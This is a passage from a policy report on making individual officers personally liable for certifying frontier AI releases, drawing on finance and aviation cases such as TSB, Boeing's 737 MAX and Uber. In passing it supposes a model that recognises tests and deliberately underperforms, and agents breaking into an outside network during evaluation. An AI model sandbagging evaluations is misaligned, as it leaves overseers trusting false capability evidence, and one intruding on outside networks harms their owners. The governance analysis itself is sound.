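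Supervised practice could mean doing evaluation work for two years and taking part in at least three complete release assessments, including one that ended in a refusal or delay. Without that last condition, a trainee might learn only how to write a file that supports a release.

Examiners could give candidates a safety file with, say, 20 faults inserted and score how many each candidate found. One test might have been run on an earlier version of the model, and another might count cheating as success. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden aim used the same principle and showed that teams can do such an exercise. However, the examination would only test for kinds of fault that the examiners had thought of, and there would be nobody already qualified to examine the first examiners.

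The qualification would also have to expire, because AI evaluation methods can become outdated quickly. A Qualified Person who missed two years of developments in tablet testing would probably cope, but an evaluator who learned the job on ExploitBench would already need to know why Astra's perfect score on it proved so little. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, and an individual signer could retake the file exercise every two years.

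### Where the people would come from

Most people with the expertise to sign work for the developers, which have the models, the computing power and the incident records. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants, and calls its own attempt an experiment. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). These powers make it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but they do not increase the number of capable reviewers.

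Little public data exists on how many people could be qualified to sign. Anthropic promises to show its final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, but many of them could not judge all of the evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute, one of the largest outside evaluators, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but they work for the state and already have their own research programme.

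A rough estimate shows how hard it could be to find enough qualified people. If each of the twelve developers in METR's comparison needed a specialist for each of the four fields and one person to sign for the whole model, they would need 60 people in total. Each would also need a deputy to cover absences, bringing the total to 120. This is slightly more than the institute's technical staff in 2025, and it does not include the evaluators who produce the evidence. Personal liability could also put some candidates off.

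The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed verifiers and whether they could meet demand. Congress could ask it to count qualified individuals as well, which would provide the first reliable figures on how many people could sign under a certification rule.

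Rules on independence can worsen the shortage of qualified signers. A statute that barred anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the previous five years would exclude many of the people who know how these models behave. It would be better to let former employees sign once they have sold their shares in the developer, and to bar them from returning to it for a year or two afterwards. A rule could also start with company employees as signers and transfer some fields to outsiders as more qualified outsiders become available. Cyber security is the obvious field to transfer first, since it already has many professional independent testers.

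### One signature or several

A single signer makes responsibility clear, because investigators know whom to ask if something goes wrong and the signer cannot assume that a colleague checked the difficult part. But a single signer for a frontier model would have to accept other people's conclusions in at least two of the four fields.

Having several people sign the same statement can make the checking worse. Suppose one careful signer would find a particular flaw 80% of the time. Five signers who skim the file because others are reading it too might each find the flaw only 20% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If all five stayed careful and independent, they would miss the flaw only about once in 3,000 cases. Extra signatures therefore help only if each signer still feels responsible for the result.

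Dividing the statement by field solves this problem but leaves gaps between the fields. For example, a biologist might certify that a model is below the company's threshold because it scores poorly on tests of biological knowledge, while a behaviour specialist accurately reports elsewhere in the file that the model sometimes recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Both have signed true statements, but the behaviour specialist's finding makes the biologist's evidence unreliable, and no one is responsible for noticing this.

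One person therefore has to sign for the whole. The FRONTIER Act has a similar arrangement for verifiers. A verifier may hire specialist organisations to assess parts of a developer's work. These organisations take on the same duties for those parts, including the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, but the verifier remains fully responsible for the assessment and the final report.

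For a release certificate, each specialist would sign the factual statements about one field, identify the exact model version they tested and list the evidence they could not get. The lead signer would check that the specialists had all assessed the same version, that no finding in one field undermined the evidence in another, and that every serious danger had been assessed. The lead signer would then give a reasoned opinion on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In the example, the lead signer would send the biology results back for retesting with methods meant to stop the model from underperforming.

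The lead signer should be able to refuse even if all the specialists have signed. A specialist's refusal is harder to deal with. If each of four specialists independently and wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, about 19% of safe models would face at least one mistaken objection. But if the lead signer could simply overrule specialists, their signatures would mean little. One solution is to keep the disputed function switched off while a specialist from outside the company reviews the objection. If the outside specialist disagreed with the objection, the lead signer could release the function but would have to attach both opinions to the certificate.

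The natural choice for lead signer would be the designated safety officer, who would have a statutory veto and no shares that gain from a launch. The officer would not need to repeat the biologist's work, but should know enough to ask how the biologist ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and to recognise an evasive answer. The certificate should record such questions and answers. If the model later caused harm, investigators could see whether the specialist had given a wrong answer or the lead signer had never asked.

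## Choosing the fault standard and the penalty

A certificate that records the lead signer's questions and the specialists' answers helps investigators identify who made a mistake. Whoever drafts the rule still has to decide which mistakes deserve punishment and how severe it should be. Regulators usually fine the company when its product does harm, so a rule that also punishes an individual needs a justification.

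### Why punish a person as well as the company

The people who decide on a release gain from it immediately, while the company pays for any harm later. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of a company and will receive a $3 million bonus if a model launches this quarter. The launch carries a 1% chance of a $500 million penalty for the company. That penalty would reduce the value of her shares by about $500,000, so her expected loss is $5,000. She may also have sold the shares or left the company by then.

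A catastrophe can also cost more than the company owns. If a company with $50 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where the damage from an accident could exceed what any industry could pay its victims. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident causes.

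The opposing view is that company liability is enough if it is large and insured. A company that expects to pay for all the harm has a strong reason to tie bonuses to safety and dismiss careless managers, and it can identify them more easily than a prosecutor can. Its insurer has a reason to inspect its precautions and charge more for a dangerous release. Company liability also doesn't require proof of what a particular officer was thinking.

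The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, takes this approach by classing the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that traditionally covers blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable no matter how careful they had been. The bill would apply to harm that kills at least 100 people, injures at least 500, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Each developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then recover a share from the others.

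This case is persuasive for harm that the company can pay for. The largest developers could probably cover $1 billion, and a personal fine would add little to that. The case is much weaker for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the model bill does not require developers to carry insurance. The bill may also make individuals liable, because it defines a developer to include any person who controls one through day-to-day authority over the release of models, and it excludes board members only if they lack that authority. A court could read this as covering a chief executive, who would then be liable even without fault. A legislator who wants to make only companies liable should explicitly exclude their officers.

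### What a signer's money can deter

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a person deciding whether to break a rule compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. The signer has $5 million in assets and a 50% chance of being held liable if the harm occurs. Her expected loss is 1% × 50% × $5 million, or $25,000, which is one four-hundredth of the expected harm. If she were certain to be held liable for the harm, her expected loss would still be only $50,000, and a fine above $5 million would not increase it, because she could not pay the excess.

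The signer in the earlier example, who held $2 million in shares, expected to lose $100,000 by refusing to sign. If she had the same $5 million in assets and considered only money, she would sign whenever the chance of catastrophe was below 4%, the point at which her expected penalty would also be $100,000. At 4%, the expected harm to other people would be $40 million. Fines on individuals therefore cannot be large enough to reflect catastrophic risk.

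Disqualification and prison take away things other than savings. An officer who earns $555,000, the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, and could earn $200,000 in other work would lose $3.55 million over a ten-year ban. But she would also discount that loss by its probability. With a 1% chance of catastrophe and an even chance of being held liable if one occurs, the expected loss is less than $18,000. Prison and disgrace may frighten people more than this kind of calculation implies, since few people reason this way about losing their freedom or reputation.

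A rule can raise the likelihood of punishment more easily than its severity. Criminologists, notably Daniel Nagin, have generally found that the certainty of detection deters more than a long sentence does. If a rule punishes only signers whose models cause catastrophes, almost no signer will face a penalty. Suppose instead that inspectors examine a quarter of all certificates each year and have an 80% chance of noticing that a signer never read the incident records. A careless signer then has a 20% chance of punishment. A two-year ban would cost her $710,000 in lost earnings, so the expected penalty is $142,000, which is more than she would lose by refusing to sign.

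This kind of inspection punishes careless or dishonest checking even when no harm follows, but it does much less about an officer who reads everything and honestly underestimates the danger.

### Four standards of fault

Under a **knowledge** standard, prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the statement was false. This protects signers who make honest mistakes, but it also rewards those who avoid finding out whether the statement is true. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose 2013 findings led to the UK's Senior Managers Regime, complained that bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

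**Recklessness** covers a signer who knew of a serious risk and unreasonably went ahead. Britain has had a version of this standard for bank failures since 2016. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail commits a crime if he or she knew of that risk and behaved far below what one could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. No prosecution has been reported.

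The **reasonable steps** standard, a form of negligence, compares the signer with a competent person in the same post, so the signer cannot plead ignorance if a competent person would have asked. Common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although boats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a signer could not excuse a missing test by showing that other developers also skipped it.

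**Liability by position** requires no proof of knowledge or carelessness. The best-known examples come from American food and drug law. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he had not done so. An officer has a defense if he proves he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park's fines totaled $250, but in 2015 a court sentenced two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak, even though the government had accepted that it had no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated.

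Even liability by position requires a defined violation. For example, the law prohibits selling contaminated food, and a laboratory can test an egg for salmonella. The table applies the four standards to the four statements an officer could sign.

| Statement | Knowingly false | Reckless | No reasonable steps | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the report is accurate and complete | Provable if she had seen the omitted result | Provable if someone warned her of a gap | Provable if she skipped the listed inquiries | Would punish clerical errors |
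| Framework: the company followed its own rules | Provable if she knew of a skipped step | Provable if she ignored signs of one | Provable from the test schedule and logs | Workable, but punishes colleagues' hidden mistakes |
| Standards: the safeguards passed an outside test | Provable if she knew that the released version differed | Provable if she knew of late changes and did not ask | Provable if nobody compared the versions | Workable once a standard exists |
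| Risk: the benefits outweigh the danger | Provable only if she privately believed otherwise | Provable if she dismissed a specific written warning | Hard until there are comparable signers | Makes any catastrophe an offence |

Hindsight distorts the last row most. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment about a city deciding whether to pay for flood precautions at a bridge. About three-quarters of the participants asked to decide in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those told that a flood had followed judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

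A catastrophe is usually weaker evidence that the signer was careless than it seems. Suppose careless signers certify one release in ten, and their releases have a 2% chance of catastrophe, against 1% for careful signers' releases. Out of 1,000 releases, we would expect two catastrophes from careless signers and nine from careful ones, so when a catastrophe happens, there is about an 82% chance that the signer was careful.

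An investigator can check the other three statements against the files as they stood on the day of signing, and the answer doesn't depend on how the release turned out. For the risk statement, the catastrophe may be the main new evidence, so the reasons the officer recorded should carry more weight than the outcome.

### American officers who certified false accounts

Finance has the longest record of personal certification. Under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive or chief financial officer who certifies a periodic report knowing that it breaches securities law or does not fairly present the company's condition faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

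Prosecutors have rarely used the section on its own. They usually charge older offences such as securities fraud, sometimes adding a charge of false certification. Their first case under it against a chief executive showed how hard knowledge is to prove. Richard Scrushy had run the hospital company HealthSouth, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud and testified against him. He denied knowing about the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. Cases may be rare because the threat works or because chief executives can keep their distance from the evidence, and we cannot tell which from the number of prosecutions.

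In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant reaction in share prices, either for companies that certified or for those that did not. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares of banks covered by the order rose when the chief executive certified, and that the gains were linked to how hard a bank was for outsiders to assess.

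The two results may be compatible, since investors learn more from a signature when they have few other sources of information, as with Hirtle's banks and frontier developers. But a rise in share prices reflects what investors believed and does not establish that officers checked their accounts more carefully.

Corrections of past accounts are a more direct measure. They increased for several years after 2002 and then fell, but more corrections could mean worse accounts or better detection. The effect of the signature is also hard to isolate because the same Act introduced outside audits of internal controls and a new body to supervise auditors. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* proposes the same combination of certification, audit and oversight, so the signature's effect would be equally hard to isolate there.

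### Ten years of the Senior Managers Regime

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, reviewed the British regime after four years. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers surveyed and 96% of the firms reported a meaningful improvement in the industry's behaviour. About 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

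The PRA acknowledged that these figures need caution, because the firms were answering their own regulator. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned. A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group outside the regime.

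The evidence on consequences was weaker. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but they had begun doing so under earlier pay rules, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to the practice. In about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 disciplinary actions against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, across some 7,850 senior posts. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of older standards.

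The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Few led to well-known penalties. Earlier, in 2018, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, under a conduct rule that also covered junior staff.

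The Duty of Responsibility lets the regulators penalise a manager for a breach in his or her area. The 2013 legislation would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in May 2016, two months after the regime began. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, written in May 2026, reports that regulators had brought no cases under the duty. If copied, the duty would probably work mainly by making managers keep better records.

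### TSB's chief information officer

The nearest parallel to a technology sign-off is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, whose attestation supported a computer migration that failed in April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what he did and how the regulator set his fine.

TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but continued to run on Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB and planned to move TSB's 5.2 million customers to a new version of its own platform, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015, so he was supervising his former business.

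The migration slipped from November 2017 to April 2018. In January TSB's risk staff warned that keeping to April would make it difficult to complete a clean round of testing before the dress rehearsals. Some services, such as cash machines and the mobile app, had already moved, and testing had missed some of their defects. After the main migration, TSB would have practically no way back to the Lloyds system.

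SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April it wrote to Abarca that three of the four had confirmed they were ready, and that it did not expect the remaining tests to cause concern. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the final decision on 18 April.

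The board relied on a 972-page file that included an attestation from the head of each business function. Abarca's attestation had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations. The paragraph ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's confirmation letter was in an electronic evidence store but not in the board's papers.

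The data moved successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but TSB's online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with outsourcing rules. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances, and TSB had not formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier faults. The regulator described the confirmations as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly, so a rule that punished only knowing or reckless conduct would probably not have applied to him.

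The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It saw no need to increase the fine for deterrence. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023) reports that the bank paid £48.65 million in fines and £32.7 million in redress to customers. His fine was about 0.1% of the bank's fines and redress combined, and came almost five years after the migration.

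For a signer who earns $555,000, the same formula gives a fine of $83,250, or about $58,000 after the discount. Even if the fine were certain, it would be less than the $100,000 the earlier signer expected to lose by refusing. The publicity probably hurt Abarca's career more than the payment did. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes the case as the first for breach of the rules specific to senior managers.

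An AI officer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an officer had certified the test environment that Anthropic's contractor accidentally connected to the internet, relying on the contractor's confirmation that it was isolated. Her staff could easily have checked this. The case therefore supports a reasonable-steps standard for statements of fact.

The TSB case offers much less guidance on the risk statement. TSB had agreed service levels for the new platform and detailed rules on supervising a contractor, and load tests could largely show whether the platform would cope. The PRA did not have to decide how much risk of a failed migration was acceptable. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements, so a similar duty for model releases would require little until somebody wrote those requirements.

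### The 2026 reforms and the debate about AI

The British government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. In October 2026 the two regulators proposed abolishing the Certification Regime, which requires firms to confirm every year that staff below the top level are fit for their jobs. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) puts the expected savings from the package at about £2 billion over ten years. Firms would notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs, but expects about 43% fewer applications.

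The regulators recognise that lighter rules may increase risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). The FCA would also remove the "other overall responsibility" function, which Abarca held, from firms that it alone regulates, because firms had overused it as a catch-all. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes would take effect later that year at the earliest.

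The proposals would keep senior managers personally responsible but reduce the paperwork. A bill before Parliament would also move much of the detail from statute into regulators' rules. The Treasury's response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), explains that detailed legislation had seemed necessary when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. An AI statute could start with a similar division, setting the duty, fault standard and maximum penalty and leaving a regulator to decide the form and frequency of certificates.

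British regulators rejected a separate post responsible for banks' use of AI. The manager responsible for retail lending therefore answers for the AI used in it, as Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

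The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a manager who approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that the technology has unavoidable limits, and the safeguards are imperfect. The tool cuts decision time from a month to two days and reaches the same result as before for 95% of customers, but it fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but concedes that this is arguable under the present rules. Like her, an officer who signs a risk statement would be weighing a known danger against a benefit.

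The FCA responded in October with 20 short case studies and no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the good practice it described includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their area and seeking expert help where needed. Some firms had deployed tools before deciding who could challenge them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples are illustrative, so the manager in the law firm's scenario still could not be sure of her position.

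The regulators' November proposals on cyber security are more concrete. They would use a published framework from the National Cyber Security Centre as a key benchmark, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). A manager could then compare the firm's defences with an outside document. A regulator could likewise use a published framework as a benchmark for the security of model weights and test environments.

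### Choosing a standard without evidence on catastrophes

Evidence from finance cannot show whether personal liability prevents rare catastrophes. Companies publish accounts every quarter and computer failures are fairly common, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare before and after a rule. If a signing rule halved the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% per release, researchers would need about 4,700 releases under the rule and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. About 70 of those releases would be expected to cause catastrophes. Inspectors could learn much sooner whether signers read the files, refuse more often or find more errors, but these are only indirect signs of safety.

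A drafter should therefore choose a standard according to what investigators can prove. A signer who knowingly makes a false statement about evidence, the framework or standards could face prison, because the files can show both that the statement was false and that the signer knew it. A signer who fails to take reasonable steps to check those facts, as in Abarca's case, could face a fine and a ban of a few years, whether or not the model did harm. Investigators should apply the same test after a disaster as after a release that went well.

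For now, an officer should be penalized for the risk statement only if they did not believe it, gave no reasons for it, or recklessly dismissed a specific warning. If a careful officer turned out to be wrong, the company would pay, as far as its assets and insurance allowed.

Liability based on position suits the chief executive better than the signer. Releasing a model without a certificate, or in a version the certificate does not cover, is as definite a violation as selling contaminated eggs. If the chief executive switched off a certified filter for large customers, prosecutors would need to prove only that the released version differed from the certified one and that he had the power to prevent its release. The head of safety who signed the certificate would have committed no offence.

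## Preventing the signer from becoming a scapegoat

The head of safety who certified a model before the chief executive switched off its filter could still take most of the blame for what followed, because reporters and investigators would find her name first, on the certificate.

Scapegoating here means blaming the signer when other people had the knowledge, the power or the profit. An investigator can test for it by asking who knew about the danger, who could have stopped the release and who stood to gain from it. A signer who made a small mistake is still a scapegoat if she bears the blame for a large failure that others caused.

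### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish explains why blame for complex systems often falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. As a result, more than a third of the uranium core melted. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. News coverage over the following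 months focused on the operators' errors.

Formal authority does not keep a signer from becoming a scapegoat. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it, although the autopilot controls most of a typical flight. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to recover a plane they were more used to monitoring than flying. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' mistakes.

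A signer could be in a similar position if a statute gave her full authority over a release while the company controlled which evidence reached her and when. The comparison has limits because Elish studied operators who had minutes to react, and she examined public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she argues that those perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

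She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely publicised accident. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, but the public did not hear of them until nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the technicians escaped blame. A cyberattack that used a frontier model could be public within hours, and a release certificate would identify the signer from the first day.

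### Forkner, Sullivan and Brown

Mark Forkner was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, although he flew only simulators. Part of his job was to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the new plane differed from the old one, so the agency could decide what training pilots needed. The plane had new flight control software called MCAS, which a single faulty sensor could trigger. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

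The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that Forkner learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it. The FAA then removed all mention of MCAS from its report on the plane, and U.S. airlines' manuals left it out too.

*Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times article reprinted by AviationPros, reports that after MCAS seemed to switch on at low speed in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A Boeing test pilot testified that the apparent activation was a simulator fault. A senior engineer testified that he later confirmed the change to Forkner by telephone, but there was no record of the call. Documents showed that Boeing's engineering department had kept sending Forkner's group an outdated description of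 MCAS.

A jury acquitted Forkner of all charges in March 2022, after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers told jurors he was a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials, CBS News reported. The verdict does not prove that he knew nothing, but other people at Boeing certainly knew about the change, and none of them pointed out its significance to the FAA. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer, called Forkner "a small tooth on a small cog" but said he was "certainly not innocent".

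Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the crashes, and his trial did not examine how the company missed the flaws in its design. A January 2021 settlement had explicitly exonerated Boeing's senior management. The Justice Department later agreed not to prosecute the company if it paid $1.1 billion in fines and took remedial measures, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that reviewed the deal. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company* records that a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025. He thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but concluded that he had no authority to reject it, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026).

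Joe Sullivan's case is different because he had both the knowledge and the power. He became chief security officer of Uber in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier theft of drivers' data. In October 2016 hackers broke in by a similar route and stole the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) describes what he did next.

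Sullivan and some colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as authorised security research. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the breach had shown that some was not. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

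A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and he was sentenced to three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June (*Order List*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Uber's previous chief executive, Travis Kalanick, although Sullivan had told him that the hackers had signed the agreement. The case may therefore have left out someone who shared the blame, but Sullivan was punished for his own deception, not for the weakness that let the hackers in.

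In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers backed by Russia had planted malicious code in one of its products. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Tim Brown, but none of the executives who had certified its financial filings. The SEC alleged that Brown had approved a security statement on the company's website that praised its passwords and access controls, though he knew they were poor.

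In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, but let the fraud claims about the website statement continue against both. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*, he judged the company's warnings to investors by what it knew at the time, not with hindsight. The SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, "in the exercise of its discretion", according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not explain what had changed, and that the defendants gave up related claims against the SEC.

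No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, but he spent two years as a defendant, which is a penalty even if someone else covers the legal costs. The case is weak evidence that he was a scapegoat, because the judge thought the allegations about the website were serious enough to proceed. It is better evidence that a security chief can be sued when the executives who sign the company's filings are not.

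### Hiding a danger and choosing a risk

Sullivan was convicted for concealment, and a release certificate can fairly make its signer liable for the same conduct. It should not make the signer liable for a risk that the organisation examined and accepted.

Suppose a company's safety framework allows a release if no more than 5% of attack prompts get past the model's safeguards. In a test, 40 out of 1,000 succeed, or 4%. The officer reports this accurately, and the chief executive and the board approve the release. A month later an attacker uses one of the prompts that worked and causes $600 million in damage. The company accepted that risk knowing the test result, so it should pay for the damage.

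Now suppose the officer had also seen a second test in which 120 of 1,000 prompts succeeded, and left it out of the file. The board approved a 4% failure rate when the latest evidence suggested 12%. The officer denied the board its right to decide whether to accept the higher rate, and her statement that the report was complete was false. She should be punished even if nobody ever uses the model in an attack.

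If an engineering manager deleted the second test before the file reached her, she signed a false statement innocently and the manager is the culprit. A rule that applied only to signers would not cover him. In his appeal, Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court did not need to decide this, because Uber had that duty and he had wilfully caused it to stay silent. US law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a federal offence as though he had committed it himself. If Congress made false release certificates a crime, the same principle could apply to the manager, or to a chief executive who told the officer to leave the test out. A state law would need its own version of this principle.

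Pressure makes the distinction harder to apply. An officer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release but signs the risk statement to keep her job has stated an opinion she does not hold. She would be liable under the standard suggested earlier, but that standard is defensible only if she had a realistic way to refuse.

An AI company could also describe an incident as research, as Sullivan did with a theft. If its agents broke into an outside network during a test, the company could call the intrusion part of the evaluation and leave it out of the incident list. The appeals court held that Uber could not make the hackers' access lawful by authorising it afterwards. An AI rule should likewise define an incident by what the model did, whatever the company called it later.

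### Signs that a post is built to take blame

A company can create a post that attracts blame, either deliberately or by accident, and a candidate may not be able to tell which. The table lists five warning signs and what a candidate should get in writing before accepting.

| Warning sign | Effect on the signer | What to get in writing |
|---|---|---|
| She reports to the head of product | The person who judges her work needs the launch | A reporting line to the board, which also sets her pay |
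| She sees only summaries | She cannot notice what someone left out | Access to raw results, incident logs and the staff who ran the tests |
| She has days to review the file | She signs parts she has not read | A minimum review period that starts when the file is complete |
| She would lose her job by refusing | She signs against her own judgment | Protected pay, and removal only by a board vote |
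| Managers overrule her in conversation | The file shows only her approval | A log of objections that her manager cannot edit |

A signer's review period is easy to check against the length of the file. TSB's board received a 972-page file before the migration over which its chief information officer was later fined. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about 32 hours. An officer who received a file that long on Wednesday evening for a Friday evening launch could read about half of it in two eight-hour days, with no time left for questions.

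Most companies show at least one of these signs, and a small developer may have no choice about some of them. A candidate learns more from how the company responds when she asks it to change them. If it will not put the reporting line or the review period in writing, she should assume that it cares more about getting her signature than about having her check the release.

### Testing the remedies

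**A written statement of responsibilities** would list who runs the tests, who can change a safeguard and who decides on a release. Noon writes that after a failure, regulators and courts reconstruct who raised the risk, who oversaw that area and who reviewed the result, and that if the organisation cannot answer, responsibility falls on whoever happens to be present. At Boeing, Forkner was responsible for giving the FAA complete information. A written statement for the engineering department could have made someone there responsible for telling him about design changes.

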